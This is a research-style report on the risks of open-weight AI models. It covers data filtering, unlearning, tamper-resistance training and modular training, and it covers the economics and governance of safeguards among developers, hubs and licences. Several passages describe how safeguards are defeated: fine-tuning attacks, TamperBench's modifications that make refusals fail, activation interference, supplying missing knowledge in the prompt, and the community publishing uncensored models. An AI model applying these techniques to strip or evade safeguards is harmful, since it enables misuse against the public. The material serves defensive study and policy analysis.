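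2. A small AI model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and throws out those it judges risky.

Fewer than one in ten documents reached the second stage, so the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training.

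The researchers tested the filtered models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent of the original questions right, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

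The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The models showed substantial resistance for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defences that developers add after training. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those defences, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore disable a weaker safeguard by accident. The filtered models were vulnerable to direct interference with their internal activity, which made them do surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions, though not on the version without options.

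These were small models, less capable than others of their size, and the researchers had not trained them to follow instructions. The filter also discarded many harmless documents, which may have harmed the models in ways that standard tests miss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that Wallace and colleagues found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Differences in the filtering may explain why the results differ, but developers rarely publish how much data they filtered or how.

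Filtering may work better if it removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a useful article can lose a risky passage and stay in the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares the two methods. On the removed subject, the largest models trained with token filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the researchers used more computing power, which is encouraging for their use on large models. Token filtering slightly weakened the models in neighbouring parts of biology but not in other subjects.

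### Removing knowledge after training

A developer has to filter the data before the expensive part of training begins. If it discovers the danger afterwards, it has to start again. With unlearning, the developer tries to repair the finished model instead. It trains the model to do badly on the dangerous material, while also training it on ordinary material so that the model keeps its other abilities.

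O'Brien's team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a well-known 2024 method that scrambles the internal activity that harmful material sets off in a model. Before any tampering, the two defences worked about equally well and did similarly little damage to the models' general ability. Filtering's advantage appeared when the researchers trained the models further, so a developer that tested only the version it was about to release would have had no reason to prefer it.

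*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another method, which makes a model as unsure as possible about the subjects it is supposed to forget. In a model with 800 million weights, a small amount of further training reversed most of the effect. Research from 2023, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, suggests that this happens because later training tends to put a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leave them intact underneath.

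O'Brien's team also trained models on false biology, hoping this would make them harder to retrain with correct information than models that had never seen that information. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

### Training a model to resist changes

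Another approach is to repeatedly simulate attacks while training the model, adjusting its weights so that the simulated attacks achieve less. If this works, the model should resist real attacks as well.

Researchers have proposed many such methods, and often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of further training. But *Open Technical Problems* reports that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when people other than their inventors tested them. Casper puts the usual figure at a few dozen steps, and perhaps a couple of hundred at best. Methods that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. O'Brien's team left TAR, one of the best-known methods, out of its comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. Earlier tests had also found that TAR damaged unrelated abilities and still struggled to resist further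 training.

In the broadest recent test, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined 21 open-weight models, including five versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. They tried nine kinds of modification on each model and searched for the settings that did the most damage. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They counted only modifications that lowered a model's score on a general test by no more than 10 per cent, because a model that agrees to everything but no longer works well is of little use to a criminal. For every model, defended or not, at least one modification produced a score above 0.74.

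Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests. They did not test whether filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, so their result does not count against it. The result does suggest that developers should not expect refusals to last once anyone can modify the model, whatever extra training they gave it.

Comparing filtering's 10,000 steps with the several hundred of these other methods is not quite fair, because O'Brien's team was testing its own method. But the team ran the same attacks on circuit breaking, which failed much sooner, and Roland's team also found filtering more durable than unlearning. Roland's result is valuable because the other evidence comes from overlapping groups. Casper co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, *TamperBench* and *Open Technical Problems*.

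### Confining an ability to a part that the developer can withhold

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument", because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that the public version lacks, and the developer would have to train a second model to provide it. AE Studio, working with Anthropic, has developed a way to get both versions from a single training run. Roland and colleagues call it GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, and it works like this:

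1. The developer sorts the training text into general material and a few sensitive subjects. For each subject, it adds a module, a small block of extra weights, to every layer of the model.
2. When the model trains on virology, the general weights and the virology module work together to predict the next word. The module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn from it only some of the time.
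3. When the model trains on general text, the general weights learn. Now and then the developer also switches on a random module, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.
4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module from the copy it publishes, and keep it in a private copy for users it has checked.

Roland's team scored each model against an ordinary one trained on all the text. A score of 1 means that a model predicts text on a subject as well as the ordinary model does. A score of 0.5 means that it does only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. The first experiment used a tiny model, with 26 million weights, and children's stories sorted by topic. The aim was to remove topics such as alien encounters:

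| Method | Other stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular training | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores for removed topics look high because a story about aliens uses much the same language as any other story. Deleting a module still had almost the same effect as never training the model on those stories, whereas unlearning was almost completely reversed.

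The team then trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Modular training again worked almost as well as filtering, and the model did nearly as well on general text as one trained on everything. In further experiments with models of up to 5 billion weights, performance on the removed subject fell further behind as the models grew, and a fixed amount of further training restored less of it. But these scores are relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the bigger models were still better in absolute terms at the subjects they were supposed to lack. A danger threshold depends on a model's absolute ability, so a large enough model might cross it even without the module.

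Modular training worked better than filtering when the data was poorly labelled. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training text, scores for the removed subjects were 0.60 with modular training and 0.85 with filtering. A filter lets unlabelled virology through as general text, and the whole model learns from it. With modular training, the virology module has already begun to specialise, so it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from similar text. Real training data is never perfectly labelled, so this tolerance for missing labels may be the method's main advantage for open weights.

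The evidence on tamper resistance is thinner than it is for filtering. Roland's team tried to restore the model's ability in each subject with about half a million tokens of text, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien's team used. They call this a test against a limited adversary and expect more text or computing power to bring back part of the ability. Their largest model was also tiny by current standards, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 560 times as many weights. They don't yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not used the method in its products, though in Anthropic's reply to the open letter Amodei described it as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

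### What it costs to get an ability back

Ten thousand steps may be less of a barrier than it sounds because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can run a hundred can almost certainly run more. It is more useful to compare what an attacker would pay to restore an ability with what he would pay to get it elsewhere. He will presumably choose the cheaper option, so a safeguard can't raise his costs above those of the cheapest alternative.

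Training a filtered model for 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. Assuming a chip rents for $4 an hour, that would cost 17 × 2 × $4 = $136. At the same rate, the 300 steps that might defeat a weaker defence would cost about $4. Filtering therefore makes the computing for an attack more than 30 times as expensive, but almost anyone could still afford it.

Suitable training text could cost much more. The makers of the biology questions spent over $200,000 on their whole collection of texts and tests. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to gather good material. Dangerous material should be harder to gather than the fairly harmless kind used in the experiment, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

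Suppose that the text costs $50,000, so that restoring the ability costs about $50,000 in all. What the filter achieves then depends on the alternatives, for which the prices here are invented:

| Best alternative | Its price | What the attacker pays | Would a stronger safeguard help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download an equally capable model without the filter | $0 | $0 | No |
| Pay a specialist for the same help | $20,000 | $20,000 | No |
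| Train a comparable model from scratch | $5 million | $50,000 | Yes |

Without the filter, the attacker would pay nothing in any of these cases, because the published model would already have the ability. If he can hire a specialist, the filter costs him $20,000, and a filter twice as strong would cost him no more. If another developer has published a similar model without a filter, the attacker can use that model instead, so the first developer's filter does not hinder him.

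Only one person has to spend the $50,000. If he then publishes the restored model, everyone else can download it. This kind of safeguard therefore protects best against people who work alone and keep their results to themselves, and less well where a community shares modified models, as people have done with the 7,000 on Hugging Face. An attacker who lacks the skill to choose the right text or check the result may still fail, however much he spends.

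### Missing facts and general skills

Even if nobody changes the weights, a user can give a filtered model the knowledge it lacks. O'Brien's team prepared 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the summary of a particular scientific paper. When the researchers put the summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model connected to a search tool could find such a paper itself.

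Circuit breaking helped here because it made models worse at using the summaries. Models with both defences therefore resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either one alone. But no combination withstood attacks in which the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the text.

This limit may matter less than it seems. If a search tool can find a paper, so can the user, so the model adds little by retrieving it. But the model might explain what the user cannot understand, or combine what he finds in several papers. *Open Technical Problems* observes that human experts search better than novices, so a model with no background in biology may search badly too. As far as its authors knew, nobody had tested this on large models.

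Filtering seems to work best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, such as how a particular virus behaves. It works much less well on general tendencies. Researchers who filtered out toxic language found that their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, presumably because a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. Filtering also seems more durable when it removes a whole field rather than a narrow topic, so a developer that wants to be sure of removing a small dangerous area may have to give up a good deal of useful science around it. Filtering can do little to keep a particular person's likeness out of sexual images, because the offender supplies the photographs.

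Hacking ability is harder still to keep out of a model, because so much of it is ordinary programming skill. Fixing a flaw and finding one to exploit both require understanding what the code does, noticing where it goes wrong and predicting how it will handle unexpected input. A developer could filter descriptions of known exploits out of the training data, but a good programming model might work out new ones from the code. Further training can also turn general ability into hacking skill, as it did with GLM-5.3.

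The cybersecurity module in Roland's experiment does not solve this problem. The researchers trained it on papers about security, networks, operating systems and cryptography, and measured how well the model could predict such papers, not whether it could find or exploit a security flaw. Lisp was also a convenient choice for the programming module, because it is rare and the general training text contained none of it. Roland and colleagues accept that a dangerous ability may be impossible to separate cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

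These defences are therefore more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer may be able to publish a strong general model that contains little information about dangerous viruses, which would make misuse slower and more expensive. No experiment has yet produced a model that programs well but cannot be taught to hack.

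## Can many independent developers keep safeguards in place?

Filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data achieves little if an attacker can download an equally capable model from a developer who did not filter. Protection therefore depends on many independent people and companies, with nobody in charge of them all.

About ten companies train the leading open-weight models, and their decisions determine when a new ability first becomes downloadable. A far larger group modifies the models they publish. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and traced 1,033,781 links between one model and another derived from it. Much of this modification is ordinary work, such as compressing a model to fit on a laptop. A government can't negotiate with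 the owners of two million repositories the way it can with ten companies.

### Leaving safeguards to others

Suppose 20 developers could each build a safeguard. Building one costs 10 and makes a disaster less likely. The lower risk is worth 1 to each of the 20, because a disaster might bring lawsuits and bans on all of them. One safeguard is therefore worth 20 in total, twice what it costs. But its developer pays 10 and gets back only 1, so a purely self-interested developer will not build it.

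If each of the 20 developers built a safeguard, it would pay 10 and receive 20, a gain of 10. A developer that dropped out would receive 19 from the others' work and pay nothing, which economists call free riding. Dropping out leaves a developer 9 better off whatever the others do, so all of them may drop out and gain nothing.

A developer will still build the safeguard if doing so earns it more than 9 from other sources, such as hospitals that buy only well-tested models. If one safeguard works for all twenty developers, they can also split the cost, each paying 0.50 for a benefit of 1. Even if nine refused to pay, the other eleven would each pay about 0.91, slightly less than the benefit they receive.

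The example includes only the benefits to developers. Most of the people an attack would harm are members of the public, so even developers that cooperated perfectly in their shared interest might spend too little on safeguards.

### When one unguarded model is enough

In that example, every safeguard adds something, but the economist Hal Varian points out that reliability can work in other ways. His paper *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts from those that depend on the greatest effort or on the smallest. He calls the last kind "weakest link".

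Models of equal ability are close to this last kind, because an attacker can choose the one that is easiest to misuse. If one of 20 models has no safeguards, the developers of the other 19 could double their efforts without making misuse any harder for him.

Suppose that a safeguard again costs each of the 20 developers 10, but is worth 15 to each if all 20 have it and nothing if even one does not. When everyone takes part, each gains 5, and nobody wants to drop out because they would lose that gain. A developer in this position is willing to do its share as long as it can count on the rest, whereas a free rider prefers to let others do the work.

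A developer has to be very sure that the others will keep their safeguards before it takes part. If it thinks each of the other 19 has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all of them do is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 per cent. The expected benefit is 15 × 0.38 = 5.7, well below the cost of 10. At 98 per cent each, the chance is 68 per cent and the expected benefit is 10.2, so taking part is only just worth it. Inspections that let developers check on each other could therefore help as much as money.

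Real attackers are less thorough than the one in this example, and many will use whichever model is popular and never find the unguarded one. Models also differ in ability, and an unguarded copy of a small model cannot do all that a leading model can. So only the few developers with the most capable models have to keep safeguards on the most dangerous abilities, which makes agreement more realistic.

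### Careful developers can still release too much

Both examples assume that developers act in their own interests. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group can go wrong even if every member cares only about the common good. The problem arises when each member can take an action that affects everyone, and each judges for itself whether the action would do good. The most optimistic member then decides for all of them. Schubert (2022), in an Effective Altruism Forum entry, gives the example of whoever introduced rabbits to Australia. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem with auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

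Suppose several developers have each trained a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe and publishing it. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. With twenty, it is 64 per cent. The risk grows with the number of developers even if each is equally careful, and a single release makes the ability available to everyone.

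It might seem that every developer should have a veto. But developers can also mistake a harmless model for a dangerous one. If the chance of that is 5 per cent each as well, vetoes produce the opposite error just as often:

| Number of developers | Each decides alone: a dangerous model gets out | Each has a veto: a harmless model stays private | The majority decides: either mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
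| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 64% | Almost 0% |

The last column shows how much developers could gain by sharing evidence. A developer that has found no danger would probably reconsider if it learned that four others had found some. The figures overstate the gain, though, because they rest on the assumption that developers' mistakes are unrelated, and developers that use the same test tend to make the same mistakes. If all twenty relied on one test with a 5 per cent chance of missing the danger, the chance of a release would be 5 per cent instead of 64, but when the test failed, all twenty might publish at once. It is better for developers to run different tests and share the results.

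Competitors could also misuse a veto or a vote. Moonshot's rivals would have a commercial reason to call its next model dangerous, and the arrangement could become the "safety cartel" that some critics of closed companies fear.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Schubert lists several ways to apply it: a group can decide together, its members can consult each other before acting, or they can make a habit of deferring to the others. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, replies that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support the principle. Someone who acts against the consensus is sometimes right. For model weights, the case for deferring is strongest when the feared harm is severe, since nobody can take back a release, and weak when the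 worst a model might do is help people write better spam.

### What modifiers have done to published models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count of models without safeguards, covering Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. In that time, at least 1,055 accounts published 3,471 models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, and 61 per cent of those accounts published only one. Other users then repackaged these models into 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on home computers.

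The number is growing quickly. Until late 2025, modifiers published about 89 such models a month. Then a free tool reduced the job to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an earlier study, found 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 on the same site. The totals differ from each other and from Casper's count of about 7,000, probably because the researchers searched differently and had different rules for what to include.

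Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are among the models that people modify most often, and their developers train them to refuse harmful requests. Attackers' success depends only on the strongest attempt among them, because one competent person can remove a model's safeguards for everybody.

These counts are better evidence of how easily refusals disappear than of how much harm follows. About 41 per cent of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which makes them small enough to run on a good laptop and much less capable than the leading models. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that use or recommend such models. It classed a quarter as openly malicious, for example because they were designed for fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve good or bad purposes, and the largest category was general chatbots. An AI model did the sorting, and no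 person checked a sample to see how often it was wrong.

An agreement among developers is unlikely to cover a thousand accounts, some of which exist to remove safeguards. A company that trains a leading model should assume that someone will soon publish a version that refuses nothing, and should assess how dangerous that version would be before releasing the original.

### How the leading developers test

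The companies that train the models could agree on safeguards, but so far their practices vary widely. When Özcan and colleagues compared them in July 2025, Mistral had published a method for moderating what users type but no tests of dangerous abilities. Meta had a safety framework, but the framework did not commit it to publishing assessments of its models, and it released its newest open-weight models without publishing one.

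Many large developers now have written safety policies made up of conditional promises, such as a promise to restrict access to a model if a test shows that it can give a certain kind of help with weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that these policies are voluntary and that nobody knows whether companies would keep to them under pressure.

The paper also points out that developers often don't say what sort of attacker they have in mind when they test their models. One company may test whether its model helps a beginner working alone, and another whether it helps a trained team with a laboratory. Both may report that their models are safe but mean different things by "safe", so neither can learn much from the other's result. The paper proposes that developers describe the attacker before they test, using six attributes: technical skill,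 knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Without some such standard, developers cannot pool their evidence in the way that would reduce the unilateralist's curse.

Some developers have since become more careful. OpenAI tried to misuse gpt-oss before releasing it, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before its weights came out, and Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. These were separate decisions that no common rule required. The US government's review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

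Users do not seem to reward caution much either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. A model card is the page on which a developer describes its model. About 75 per cent of the models had some information on safety, but only 21 per cent had a policy stating which uses the developer forbids. Popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the differences in how much developers wrote about safety and permitted uses.

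If users preferred well-documented models, models with more documentation should have more downloads. Chae and colleagues found no such link, which suggests that developers can't expect careful documentation to bring them more users, as the free-riding example would lead us to fear. But the study counted safety-related words, and a developer can write a great deal about safety without doing much. All 500 models were also very popular, so we can't tell from the study whether poor documentation keeps other models from becoming popular.

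### Lessons from open-source software

Open-source software has had similar trouble for longer. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. For two years, attackers could have used the flaw to read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. Some of the richest companies in the world relied on OpenSSL, but Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, said it typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. After the disclosure, a group of large technology companies pledged millions of dollars to OpenSSL and other neglected projects. As in the example of the shared safeguard, not everyone had to pay, as long as enough of the big users did.

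The weak point in xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, was a single overworked volunteer. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions and gained the right to publish new versions. In early 2024 this person hid a backdoor in the tool that could have given them control of a great many servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and found the cause before the altered versions had spread to most systems.

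Both cases support paying for maintenance, and the second also shows what outsiders can find when they can read the code. But they give only limited reassurance about AI models. Website owners installed the Heartbleed repair because the flaw endangered them. Funding can produce good safeguards for people who want them, but it can't make someone who downloads a model to commit fraud keep its safeguards or install better ones.

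### Shared safety tools

ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is a non-profit that started in February 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, among others. It provides free software for finding and dealing with harmful material online. Later that year, OpenAI worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check whether text breaks a written policy. A school or small app company can use them instead of building its own filter.

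Shared safety tools, such as filters, address free riding well because a few large companies pay for them and everyone else can use them. They also reduce accidents and casual misuse. They don't solve the weakest-link problem, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the filter out.

Tools that strengthen the weights themselves would help more. For instance, developers could share a large collection of training text from which experts had removed dangerous biology. This would give small developers the most durable known safeguard at little cost. Developers would have to be discreet about what the experts had removed, because an attacker could use a list of the missing documents to work out what to look for. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that there has been little research so far on safety tools made for open-weight models.

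Free tools also take time to use. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of people who publish and reuse models on Hugging Face, found that poor tools and extra work discouraged them from adopting measures that would make models easier to trace. They also struggled to find out which model a modified one was based on, because nobody had recorded this.

### Restrictions in licences

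A licence could in principle pass a developer's rules on from one modifier to the next. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) describes a licence designed to do this for a model that writes computer code. The licence forbids certain uses. Anyone who shares a modified version must include the same or similar restrictions, and must keep the model card or write one at least as good.

In practice, the restrictions on a model soon stop appearing on models made from it. Xu and colleagues started from 1,916 models with ethical restrictions on their use and followed 133,812 models made from them, directly or through several steps. The share that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps. At that rate, about 59 per cent still show one after one step and 20 per cent after three. Beyond seven steps, at least 80 per cent of models have too little public information to tell which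 restrictions apply.

Other researchers have found the same drift. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, found that licences become more permissive as people build on each other's work. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that when programmers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive terms and released the result under a permissive licence in 35.5 per cent of cases. Leaving out a restriction doesn't cancel it, but later developers are unlikely to follow terms they can't find.

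Many developers never impose restrictions. Chae and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the 500 most popular models had permissive licences of the kind used for ordinary software. They also doubt that courts would enforce a developer's separate policy on forbidden uses unless the licence includes it. American courts have been reluctant to bind people to linked terms that they never accepted. It is also uncertain whether copyright, on which most such licences rest, protects model weights.

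Apertus is a family of fully open models from Switzerland. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), people who download the models from Hugging Face must first agree to an acceptable use policy, and the site records their agreement. But the weights come under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, and Chae and colleagues think the rights it grants are too broad to allow limits on use. Someone who downloads Apertus can also publish a copy elsewhere, and people who take that copy may never see the policy.

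Even licences written specially for responsible AI have yet to face a serious test in court. An expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that they can create a "false sense of security", because developers may assume that users are obeying them. Licences are probably still worth having, because they tell companies that want to behave well what the rules are.

### What model hubs can enforce

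Model hubs have more practical power than licences, because they can refuse to host a file. 10a Labs found that three accounts had made 52 per cent of the compressed copies of models without safeguards. If Hugging Face removed those accounts, more than 4,200 copies would go, but almost 4,000 would remain, and other sites host many of the same models. One of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data, but copies of what it had published survived elsewhere.

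Hubs do not always enforce their rules, as the sexual deepfake add-ons on Civitai showed. They can also use their power for reasons unrelated to safety. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, report that Hugging Face removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023. Its staff cited a licence clause, but it remained unclear who had asked for the removals. If governments or companies give hubs more responsibility for safety, hubs should have to publish their reasons for each removal.

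A more modest rule would require every uploader to declare which restrictions apply to a model. Xu and colleagues simulated this rule and compared it with one under which a new model automatically inherits the terms of the model it came from. Inheritance helped only if the hub enforced it almost perfectly, because many models descend from ones with no stated terms to inherit. Compulsory declarations made restrictions easier to trace even with moderate enforcement. They would help honest developers who modify models and make it easier to see which accounts ignore the rules, though a determined criminal could still lie on the form.

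### The framework of November 2026

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* attempts to set common practice for the leading developers. Five people from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and three from Z.ai wrote it after workshops in Paris and Shanghai. It adapts a more general framework that Concordia and the Shanghai AI Lab published in July. Much of that earlier framework assumed that a developer could control access to its model after release.

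Tse and colleagues limit their advice to models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best models. They recommend that a developer take these steps:

1. Before training, filter dangerous material out of the data, and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.
2. Before release, fine-tune the model as an attacker would, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the results with what people can already use. Repeat the relevant tests after any important change.
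3. Place the model in one of three zones, which determine how to release it.
4. After release, watch for modified versions on public sites, and share warnings about incidents with other developers and hubs.

The zones work like this:

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even after someone has removed the safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation |
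| Yellow | Tolerable only with further protections | Release in stages, or only to approved users, or through a controlled service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and assess the model again |

They also say that hubs, hosting companies and businesses that adapt models should set up their own safety procedures, and suggest that hubs take over some of the identity checks that a closed developer would make.

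The framework is advisory, with no penalties and no list of companies that have agreed to follow it. Each developer chooses a zone for its own model by weighing the model's abilities, its likely users and attackers, and how well society could cope with an attack, but there is no formula for combining these factors. Tse and colleagues expect developers with different attitudes to risk to reach different conclusions about the same model. Such disagreements create the conditions for the unilateralist's curse, and the framework has no procedure for settling them.

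Z.ai helped write the framework, and other Chinese developers may take advice more seriously from a company that publishes leading models itself. But the framework presents Z.ai's own staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, although that model's safeguards did badly in Anthropic's tests. An outside body would be better placed to judge whether the release belonged in the green zone.

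The second step is probably the most useful. If the ten or so leading developers all tested their models as an attacker would, described the attacker in the same terms and showed each other the results, a developer that had misjudged its own model would have a good chance of finding out in time. Such an agreement would need far fewer participants than one that included modifiers. But it would be fragile, because if even one leading developer published a dangerous model anyway, everyone would have access to it.

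## Do richer closed companies absorb open projects?

An agreement among the leading open developers would lose its point if those developers stopped publishing, or if richer companies took over what they had built. That could happen in at least five ways:

1. A closed company uses the results that open projects publish and publishes none of its own.
2. A company builds a paid product on weights that somebody else paid to train.
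3. A closed company hires the people behind an open project.
4. A company buys the project, or a platform on which the project depends.
5. A sponsor that used to pay for open models stops publishing them.

### Using results without publishing any

Suppose open groups together produce 40 units of knowledge in a year and a closed firm produces 60. The firm can read everything the groups publish, so it ends the year with 100 units, while the groups have only their own 40.

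This looks like an argument against publishing, but the groups also learn from each other. If there are four of them and each produces 10 units, the possibilities are:

| Who publishes | Each open group has | The closed firm has | The firm's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 60 | 50 units, or 6 to 1 |
| The groups, to everyone | 40 | 100 | 60 units, or 2.5 to 1 |
| The groups, only to each other | 40 | 60 | 20 units, or 1.5 to 1 |
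| Everyone | 100 | 100 | None |

Publishing leaves each group with four times as much knowledge as it would have had alone. It also increases the firm's lead in units of knowledge, though the lead shrinks as a ratio. A group that wants to give hospitals a good free model should publish, because its model gets better, but a group that has to outsell the firm may regret publishing. The groups would do best against the firm by sharing only among themselves, but then they would no longer be open, and other universities and small companies would get nothing.

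The example overstates the firm's gain if the firm would have discovered some of the 40 units anyway. It understates the gain in another way, because a rich company can try a published idea on far more computers than its inventors have.

Nobody can measure how much closed companies take from open research, because they seldom reveal what goes into their models. OpenAI withheld even the model's size from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. In the best-known case, a poorer company used a richer one's research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, which then had far less money than Google, built ChatGPT on it. A company can gain this way without being richer, as long as it publishes less than it uses of others' published work.

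### Selling a model that someone else trained

Most open developers want people to build products on their models, including paid ones. The coding company Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. SpaceX later bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in shares, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). SpaceX was also paying for customers, staff and software, so Moonshot's work accounts for at most part of the price. Moonshot had no automatic claim to any of that money.

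Hosting companies compete with the developer more directly, because they sell the same model. When Meta released the weights of a large model in October, seven outside platforms, including Groq and Together AI, offered it the same day, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A host has to pay for computers and electricity but does not have to recover the cost of training, so it can profit at a price too low to sustain the developer.

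In an example with invented numbers, a developer spends $100 million on training, and it costs anyone $1 to process a million tokens with the finished model. The developer has to earn back the $100 million from whatever it charges above $1:

| Price per million tokens | Left over after computing | Sales needed to recover the training cost |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.00 | 100 million |
| $1.25 | $0.25 | 400 million |
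| $1.05 | $0.05 | 2 billion |
| $1.00 | Nothing | Impossible |

If only the developer can sell the model, it may be able to charge $2 until somebody offers a better one. Once several hosts have the weights, each can win customers by undercutting the others, and the price falls towards $1. A host that charges $1.05 earns 5 cents from its first sale. The low prices that supporters count among the main benefits of open weights therefore come partly at developers' expense.

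The developer has some protection. It knows the model best and may run it more cheaply than anyone else. If its computing costs were $0.80 instead of $1, a price of $1.05 would leave it 25 cents per sale instead of 5, so it would need 400 million sales instead of 2 billion. It can also use the licence to charge large hosts, as Moonshot does. Meta published its October model under its own licence with "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use it free but presumably not the largest companies.

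Z.ai's revenue in 2024 was about 312 million yuan (some $43 million), according to the prospectus for its January 2026 stock-market listing in Hong Kong. It spent seven times as much, about 2.2 billion yuan, on research and development that year. Most of the revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems. A rival host can't take that business just by downloading the weights, because customers are paying for installation and support.

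The figures show that Z.ai needed investors to pay for its models. An open developer in that position can keep publishing only while its investors agree to it, and they may lose patience if hosts keep most of the profit. The figures are older than the GLM-5 models, so they are a poor guide to Z.ai's sales today. They also don't prove that publishing weights caused the losses, since OpenAI has spent far more than it earned while keeping its best models closed.

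### Hiring the people

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, who created the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, but the project was to continue under a foundation with OpenAI's support. OpenClaw was still active in July, when it signed the letter on open weights under its own name, as Microsoft's copy shows.

OpenClaw is a program that runs models, though, and any competent programmer can continue from its published code. A project that trains models is more vulnerable to a rival hiring its staff. Its existing weights remain available, but the skill needed to train the next model leaves with the staff. If a small laboratory publishes its weights without the training code and data, newcomers may not be able to reproduce even its latest model. Full open-source release therefore gives a project some protection against losing its staff, which open weights alone do not.

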